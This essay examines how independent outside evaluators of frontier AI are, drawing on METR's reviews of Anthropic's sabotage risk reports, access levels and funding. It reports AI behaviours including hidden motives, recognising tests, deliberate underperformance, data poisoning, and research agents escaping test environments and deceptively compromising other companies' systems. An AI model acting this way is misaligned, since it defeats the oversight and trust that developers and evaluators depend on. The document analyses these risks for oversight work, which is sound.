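People outside the company can also review its argument claim by claim. METR developed a format for this in 2025, when Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The report covered nine ways in which a model might make a catastrophe more likely, such as poisoning the training data of later models or weakening safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

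METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses each major claim on three criteria. The first is adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and whether a little more investigation could easily have changed what the evidence showed. The second is analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim and the confidence placed in it. The third is whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from any source. METR grades individual issues as minor, significant or critical, and later applied the same scale to the staff survey on Opus 4.6.

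| Claim in the pilot report | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree |
| It is unreliable on highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
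| Poisoning later models' training data adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issues | Agree |

Separating these judgements lets METR accept a conclusion while rejecting an argument for it. Anthropic cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 with malicious instructions as evidence that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a capable model can also be easy to trick, but still agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks.

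METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 would have to work out a strategy to conceal bad motives, and that its written reasoning would show signs of this. METR replied that training might have taught the model not to mention such motives, in which case it would need no strategy. Similarly, a model might learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. METR considered this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4 and judged that it did not create a significant risk of sabotage. The same possibility would be much more worrying in a stronger model.

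METR received the draft on August 20, 2025, and both the draft and METR's review went through several revisions before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a parallel review. Anthropic reports that both groups of reviewers endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The exercise led the company to revise its threat models substantially and change some of its training practices.

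These revisions improved the report but hid some of the evidence about Anthropic's judgement. Readers see an argument that METR has already helped to correct, and they can tell only roughly from the issue counts how much weaker the first draft was. METR (2026) handled this better in May by publishing both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, so readers could compare them.

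Some reviews in this format have also been less favourable. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Opus 4.6 but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In May it went further and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with that conclusion for other reasons. METR could express both judgments because the format doesn't limit reviewers to agreeing or disagreeing with a section as a whole.

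The evidence available to METR has varied much more than the wording of its verdicts suggests. METR says that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the March review and supplied a draft of an internal review. METR used only the report for its October 2026 review of the misalignment section, but had extensive non-public data for its November review of the section on automated research. Its "we agree" is therefore better supported in the November review than in the October one.

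### Complete answers that were wrong

One objection to structured self-assessment is that a company can look careful by filling in every item, whether or not its conclusion is true. The virology test in OpenAI's o3 report shows how this could happen. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

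If OpenAI had completed every STREAM item for the original test and claimed that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology laboratories, the claim would probably have been wrong. This could have happened even if the report had given the number of questions, the marking, the model version and the uncertainty correctly. A report can satisfy the item on alternative conditions without changing the answer format, for example by varying the model's tools. OpenAI could not have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended format, because SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, although 59% is far from a perfect score and chance may have contributed.

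The pilot sabotage report contained an error of this kind. METR had asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions behind the review. These assumptions included that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's full abilities, that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to conceal its intentions instead of changing them. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

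Nothing suggests that Anthropic answered dishonestly. The checklist still helped, because it produced a definite statement that METR could question, but the completed form alone would have given METR false confidence. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five knowledgeable employees would recognise and mention a particular error, a single interview has a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten independent interviews have a chance of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

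METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A dishonest company could give false answers, share only reassuring documents or steer reviewers away from employees who knew the truth. The pilot therefore shows that a cooperative developer can improve its argument through review, but not that the method would expose an uncooperative one.

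A developer can also leave a danger out of its argument. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models to provide feedback for training. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for reviewers. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider these platforms and rated the risk "very low". It has since raised its rating for that period to "low".

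Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did little harm, assuming Sonnet 5 did not miss dangerous conversations. But even if Anthropic had fully supported every claim in its February report, it could still have been wrong about the overall risk, because no claim covered the platforms. The company also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

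Claim 7 of the August report's misalignment argument, that Anthropic has considered the threats well enough, has to cover omissions like this. Anthropic devotes about two pages to this claim, compared with nine to the claim about hidden capabilities. It is also the hardest claim to test with a checklist, because a checklist can include only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Reviewers could instead list the threats themselves before reading the developer's list, then compare the two.

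Mowshowitz had been sceptical of regular risk reports but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they have proved valuable, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it did not have to reveal. That view assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst information.

Developers can make a structured assessment harder to satisfy with paperwork alone by including claims that later events could disprove. In the pilot review, METR advised Anthropic to state which evidence was critical to its conclusion, to test its monitoring on models with known faults, and to predict more often how new models would perform. If a company predicts that its next model will fail at a certain kind of task and the model succeeds, the company and its reviewers learn that the company's understanding of the model was wrong.

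## What makes an evaluator independent

METR could improve Anthropic's risk argument only because Anthropic cooperated. Anthropic invited METR to review the argument, wrote the claims that METR examined and could block publication, but it did not pay METR. METR was therefore independent in some respects but not in others.

At least six kinds of control affect an evaluator's independence, and a developer may have some of them without the others.

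| Control over | How a developer could use it |
|---|---|
| Payment | Give more work to evaluators who reach welcome conclusions |
| Choice of evaluator | Pass over a strict one |
| The question | Keep its weakest safeguards out of scope |
| The text | Ask for softer wording or remove evidence |
| Publication | Block a critical report altogether |
| The relationship | Withdraw access to models, staff or computing power |

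A university team that uses a government grant to test a publicly available model decides what to study, what to write and whether to publish, but the developer can still close its account. A developer may also pay a consultancy under a contract that guarantees access and the right to publish. The consultancy has more financial reason to please the developer, but its access is more secure than the university team's.

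*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the infrastructure it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and model access. Among 12 African evaluation projects, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Joint tests by national AI institutes showed a similar division. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. An evaluator can therefore be free of the developer's influence but unable to run its own test.

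Developers usually have more bargaining power than evaluators when a model is not yet public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that companies control the terms whether they invite evaluators or hire them. A company has little incentive to invite evaluators and can still restrict what they report if it does, while paying them can create a conflict of interest.

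### An unpaid evaluator that needs access

METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but they give it access to models and many free tokens, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations.

METR has also tightened its rules on donations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

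Refusing money does not remove the need for access. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out *N* more assessments at a company, and publishing a particular claim raises the chance that the company will end the relationship by *d*. The expected cost of publishing the claim is

*d* × *N* assessments

If *N* is 10 and *d* is 5%, an evaluator who makes the claim loses half an assessment on average. Most evaluators would accept that loss to report a serious danger, but they might drop a small criticism even if nobody at the company threatens them. They might also drop a serious criticism if it would make the company much more likely to end the relationship.

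METR also has a strong reason to publish criticism, because donors and readers value its credibility. It reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and it raised several significant objections to Anthropic's staff survey. Its need for access has not stopped it from criticising companies, although outsiders cannot know how many criticisms it left out.

### How METR's publication terms changed

OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought company review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant as robust formal oversight.

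The control AI companies had over external evaluators' reports in 2026 ranged from Anthropic's general veto over METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) to no right of approval for the four companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Companies' power over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor issue |
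| May 8 | Automated research at Anthropic | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| May 19 | Internal AI agents at four companies | No veto, but each company could redact its own information or leave | Some supporting details came out |
| October 20 | Misalignment at Anthropic | Veto and redaction | Minor changes, no redactions |
| November 5 | Automated research at Anthropic | Redaction, which METR could disclose | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

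The October review looks like a step backwards, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

A company's power to veto reviews can mislead readers even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviews are critical and companies block half of those. Readers will see 90 reviews, 10 of them critical, so the critical share falls from 20% to 11%. An evaluator may also soften a review to avoid a veto, which leaves no record.

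Anthropic reduced the first problem by allowing METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked the review, outsiders would have noticed that it never appeared. Despite the veto, METR disclosed two awkward details that Anthropic had shared privately. Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. METR also reported that one of Anthropic's experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems.

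The November terms are better for readers because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers learn something when METR has this right and reports no important redactions, but they can infer nothing from its silence if a contract forbids such statements. Anthropic also has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

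Even with these terms, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would probably share much less without such rules. But the rules make the published report very important, because a researcher who disagrees with a redaction has few other ways to tell the public.

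### What METR admitted about the May report

The May report was METR's first industry-wide assessment of this kind, and its terms were an improvement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response, to improve accuracy or add information.

In a footnote to the summary, METR nevertheless listed several ways in which the process had favoured the companies. One was that a company expecting a bad result could have left without public notice, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they cannot know whether a fifth joined and then left.

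The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. As a result, some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR said that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the process and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

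The last admission is not necessarily serious, since editors cut weak and marginal claims all the time. It becomes a problem if unflattering claims need better evidence than flattering ones, because the report would then favour the companies. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, since a customer or regulator may want to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards. One reader commented on the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right when evaluation is voluntary, though a company under public pressure may also need a credible outsider. Because METR disclosed the pressures it faced, its report is easier to judge than one by an evaluator who faced similar pressures and didn't mention them.

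### Who funds the evaluators

Charitable funding frees an evaluator from relying on developers' money but creates other dependencies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recur among the funders of evaluators cited in system cards. Funding was significantly more concentrated than if funders and evaluators had been paired at random. The study covered only the funders that organisations disclosed.

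A simple way to describe concentration is the effective number of funders,

1 / Σ *sᵢ*²

where *sᵢ* is the share of the money that funder *i* provides. If five funders each give 20%, the effective number is five. If one gives 60% and the other four give 10% each, it is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. In the second case, evaluators have a strong reason to study what interests the largest funder, and many of them could shrink at once if that funder left.

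METR has a fairly broad funding base, which includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could easily threaten its finances. But the list of donors does not show how much each one gives.

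Critics are also concerned about evaluators' outlook and personal ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think AI could cause a catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also see existing safety and benchmarking groups as too close to the leading AI companies.

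Some evaluators have personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's security incident that summer is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier companies. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

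The timing is a good answer to concerns about the completed investigation, but METR would have to keep the investigator away from any future work on OpenAI or disclose the marriage. The point about expertise is also good because it explains why evaluators and developers know each other so well, but it doesn't make those relationships harmless.

The two criticisms imply errors in opposite directions. An evaluator who is too close to a company will tend to understate danger, while one who expects a catastrophe may overstate it. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from particular models was low or very low. That is some evidence that METR doesn't strongly tend to exaggerate, but much weaker evidence that it isn't too close to Anthropic.

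A shared outlook may affect which questions evaluators ask more than the answers they reach. *Key Institutional Considerations* observes that current plans for independent evaluation focus more on catastrophic risks from frontier models than on everyday harms from the products built on them. Evaluators who agree on what matters could all work carefully and still leave out the same subjects.

Competent evaluators with no ties are hard to find. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. A rival has plenty of expertise, but it would gain from finding faults and learning secrets. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds is therefore probably better than searching for one perfectly neutral organisation.

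Publishing the evidence also makes an evaluator's outlook matter less, because sceptical readers can check the reasoning. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

### Evidence from pollution audits and drug studies

Researchers have run a controlled trial of auditor independence in environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, but not in AI evaluation. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. They chose and paid the auditor themselves, so an auditor who reported too many violations could lose clients.

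Esther Duflo and colleagues described the trial in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left the usual system in place for one. In the other group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

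Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

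Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Since they were the same people, their honesty or skill cannot explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the terms of an evaluation affect how truthfully evaluators report, and a reason to look at METR's contracts as well as its character.

The size of the effect probably does not transfer to AI. A second team can re-measure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a model is likely to hide its goals. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas only a few organisations can test the most advanced models. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them. The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

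Rechecks are the easiest part to copy, because a second evaluator can rerun a random sample of results or regrade some transcripts. Random assignment is harder, but even with only four qualified evaluators, a neutral body could draw one by lot for each model, so that the developer could no longer choose whichever evaluator had been most lenient last time.

In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). For example, if half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67% of sponsored studies would.

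The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on standard checks of method, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias probably came from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned sponsorship at random. Companies may fund studies of their most promising drugs, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The comparison with AI is closest for claims about how good a model is, because the developer may want a low score when a test measures how dangerous the model is. Meeting every item on a methods checklist does not rule out a sponsor's influence, so evaluators should report who paid them even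 when their methods look sound.

### Conditions that evaluators have proposed

In September 2026, after several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should control their own text and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
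2. Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and loss of funding.
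5. Evaluators should have access comparable to that of senior employees who do similar work.

These conditions are stricter than the terms of METR's May report, which let companies redact any non-public information about themselves. The fourth condition most directly addresses the problem of continued access, but it is the hardest to enforce. A company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that an unflattering report was the cause. A fixed term of several years that the company cannot end early would protect the evaluator better than a promise not to retaliate.

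The letter allows developers to pay evaluators as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings. This rule alone would not have fixed the Gujarat audits, because an auditor on a fixed fee can still hope that a satisfied client will hire them again. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that companies pool their money in a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no company pays its evaluator directly. But if companies could still choose their evaluators, evaluators who wanted more work would have a reason to please them.

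The letter's signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and staff from METR, SecureBio and other organisations that could gain work or access from embedded evaluation. All signed in a personal capacity. The evaluators' interest is a reason to be careful with the claim that all frontier companies should embed them. It is less of a reason to doubt the conditions, because several of them also restrict evaluators.

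Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve fully, because an embedded team depends on the company for nearly everything it examines. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic also gave the six-person team company hardware and a place to work.

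Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI, so readers need to know how much other business it does with Anthropic. If the amount is significant, Accenture would fail the letter's first condition even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation.

### The independence of a developer's own staff

Employees cannot be independent in the way the letter requires. Their company pays them, assigns their work and can dismiss them, and many AI researchers own shares in their employer. But a company can protect them from the managers whose decisions they judge.

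In many large companies, the head of internal audit reports to a committee of the board, which makes it harder for an executive to suppress bad news. A developer could apply the same rule to the people who test its models. They should not report to whoever is responsible for meeting the release date, and their bonuses should not depend on a release. If they disagree with a decision, they should be able to record their reasons and send them to the board.

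A company can also show its internal criticism to outsiders, which keeps managers from quietly ignoring it. For the March review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review.

Staff also need to know that they will not lose their jobs or savings for voicing criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares, and it dropped the terms after the report.

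Outsiders may find it hard to judge why a company dismissed someone. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher and says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information. The researcher replies that the dismissal was really for sharing criticism with an outside evaluator.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against its critics. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researcher shared, the rules that applied to it, and how the company had treated similar cases.

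A dismissal like this could also make other employees less open with embedded evaluators, who depend on what staff will tell them. If one in five employees would mention an error, ten interviews have about an 89% chance of revealing it. If fear of dismissal halves that share to one in ten, the chance falls to about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Employees can become less open even if the company's account of the dismissal is accurate, because they respond to what they believe happened.

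Developers and evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before the work begins, what staff may share and through which channels. A board committee or an outside arbitrator could settle disputes over whether anyone had broken the agreement, so that the decision doesn't fall to managers whose work the evaluator is examining.

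## What outside evaluators may see and what the rules require

An outside evaluator may be unable to check a developer's claims, even if it is free to publish whatever it finds, because most of the evidence is inside the company. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

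### One claim at six depths of access

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. An outside evaluator with deeper access can check more of this claim.

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product breaks into test networks | An ability that refusals or filters hide |
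| A version without safeguards | Whether the model succeeds when it does not refuse | An ability that needs better prompts or more training to bring out |
| Reasoning traces | Whether failures came from confusion, a refusal or deliberate underperformance | Intentions that the model does not write down |
| Weights, the numbers that make up the model | Whether retraining the model or altering its internal activity reveals the ability | A more capable model elsewhere in the company |
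| Internal data | Whether any model did better in the company's own tests or in real incidents | Records that the company withheld or never made |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Anything that staff do not know or will not mention |

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the output, which may include the model's reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). With white-box access, they can read and change all of the model's internal activity and train it towards any goal they choose.

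Grey-box access can make rare behaviour much easier to measure. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. If evaluators can see these probabilities, they can calculate the chance that the model will write a particular command of *n* tokens:

*P*(command) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Each *p* is the probability of one token given the text before it. If a command has ten tokens, each with a probability of 40%, the model will write it about once in 9,500 attempts. Evaluators who could only send prompts would need about 29,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. However, the calculation covers only one wording of the command. If the model reasons before it acts, the evaluators still have to sample many lines of reasoning.

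White-box access is most useful when a model may be hiding something. Evaluators can look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress that activity, and see whether the model behaves differently. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in all of them. The results can still mislead, because suppressing the activity may also change the model in other ways.

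Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, which combine access to the model with information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts to several versions, including some without safeguards, and the model's reasoning | An outline of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
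| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities and the safety filters' responses | How the company ran its tests and configured the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal activity, training towards a chosen goal, and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

For the hacking claim, an evaluator at AL1 could report that one model failed with the evaluator's own prompts and tools. At AL2, it could report that the model failed even after training on examples of successful attacks. At AL3, it could also search the company's transcripts for successes that the company overlooked or explained away.

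Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They warn that one kind of access can't replace another. An evaluator who has all the training data but can only send prompts to the model may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Similarly, a team that gets thousands of internal documents but has only a week to read them can make little use of them.

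### From one model to the whole company

Even AL3 would not settle a claim about all of a developer's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers also have unreleased research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for particular customers. Any of these might be better at hacking than the model the evaluator tested. A company can also change a model's tools or filters after the test, or connect components that are safe separately but dangerous together. If a thief copies the weights, the safeguards on the public product no longer matter.

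The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be and what the auditor has to assume. Applied to the hacking claim, they would support conclusions like these:

| Level | Work and rough cost | Possible conclusion | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks on one system; $300,000 to $600,000 | This model did not break into a well-defended network in our tests | The company's statements are true |
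| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of tests, documents and interviews; $1 million or more | We repeated some of the company's hacking tests on its main models and got the same results | The samples are representative and the company is not deceiving us |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years of monitoring, with authority to examine anything; several million dollars a year | We have seen every major model, and none showed this ability | The monitoring works and nobody has tampered with it |
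| AAL-4 (very high) | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams; several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company tried to hide a model from us | Nobody has found an unknown way around the checks |

Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to detect fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult now and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, and several of its authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits.

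A higher assurance level also does not make the test more valid. If the hacking tests are a poor measure of real attacks, an auditor at AAL-4 could prove that the company had hidden no models and still be wrong about what the models can do.

### What evaluators have received

For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR received access that resembled AL1 in several respects. METR could read reasoning from the model, and OpenAI completed a checklist of the assumptions behind the evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement is useful because a company's reputation would suffer if others found it to be false. But an evaluator who has not seen the internal results has to trust the company's account of them.

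Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed ones. They can find obvious dangers, but a negative result is weak evidence of safety.

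Government institutes have sometimes seen more of the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, details of how the filters worked and lists of known weaknesses. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with white-box access. They also found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, also concludes that Apollo, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

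The most detailed record of access to an incident comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on hacking tasks compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI planned a two-day visit for the investigators but invited them back twice because the data available for earlier drafts of their report had limitations. The work took six days in all.

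The terms covered activity from July 7 to July 13 and a list of seven questions. The investigators could read the agents' transcripts but could not use the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI paid for the tokens the investigators used to analyse the transcripts, which METR valued at about $400,000 at public prices. OpenAI could also redact the report.

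Because time was short, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a GPT-5.6 model had played a small part in the incident. METR found that one of the model's summaries was substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Such errors would have been easier to catch with more time or with a model from another developer.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside a company long before its release, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its point about timing is sound, because evaluators cannot prevent harm that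 a model did before they had access to it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, far longer than evaluators stayed in 2025.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to protect some information. Access to a model's outputs can reveal trade secrets even if nobody sees the weights. Before a model chooses a token, it turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *x*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

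*z* = *Wx*

Here *W* is a fixed table of numbers and *z* is the list of scores. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, *d* is 5,000, and an outsider collects the complete scores from 6,000 prompts, at most 5,000 of those lists will be independent. The rest will be combinations of them. The outsider can therefore work out *d*, the model's width, which many companies keep secret. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this fact to find the width of commercial OpenAI models through an ordinary interface.

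Other leaks would be more dangerous. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without any safeguards. A list of weaknesses in the safety filters would help attackers get past them, and transcripts of biological tests could contain instructions for making a weapon. A malicious evaluator could also misuse a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Evaluators who work at several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Staff also have to spend time setting up and supervising access, even for trustworthy evaluators.

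Charnock and colleagues think companies can solve most of these problems with methods from other industries. Evaluators can study a model through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. They can read sensitive documents in a secure room, using temporary accounts on company computers that record what they open. A company can also give each evaluator only the files needed for their part of the work.

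Disclosure can happen in stages, with the most sensitive material going to the fewest people. One member of a team might see the full details of a biological test and tell colleagues only whether they support the developer's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a redacted report while the board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full text.

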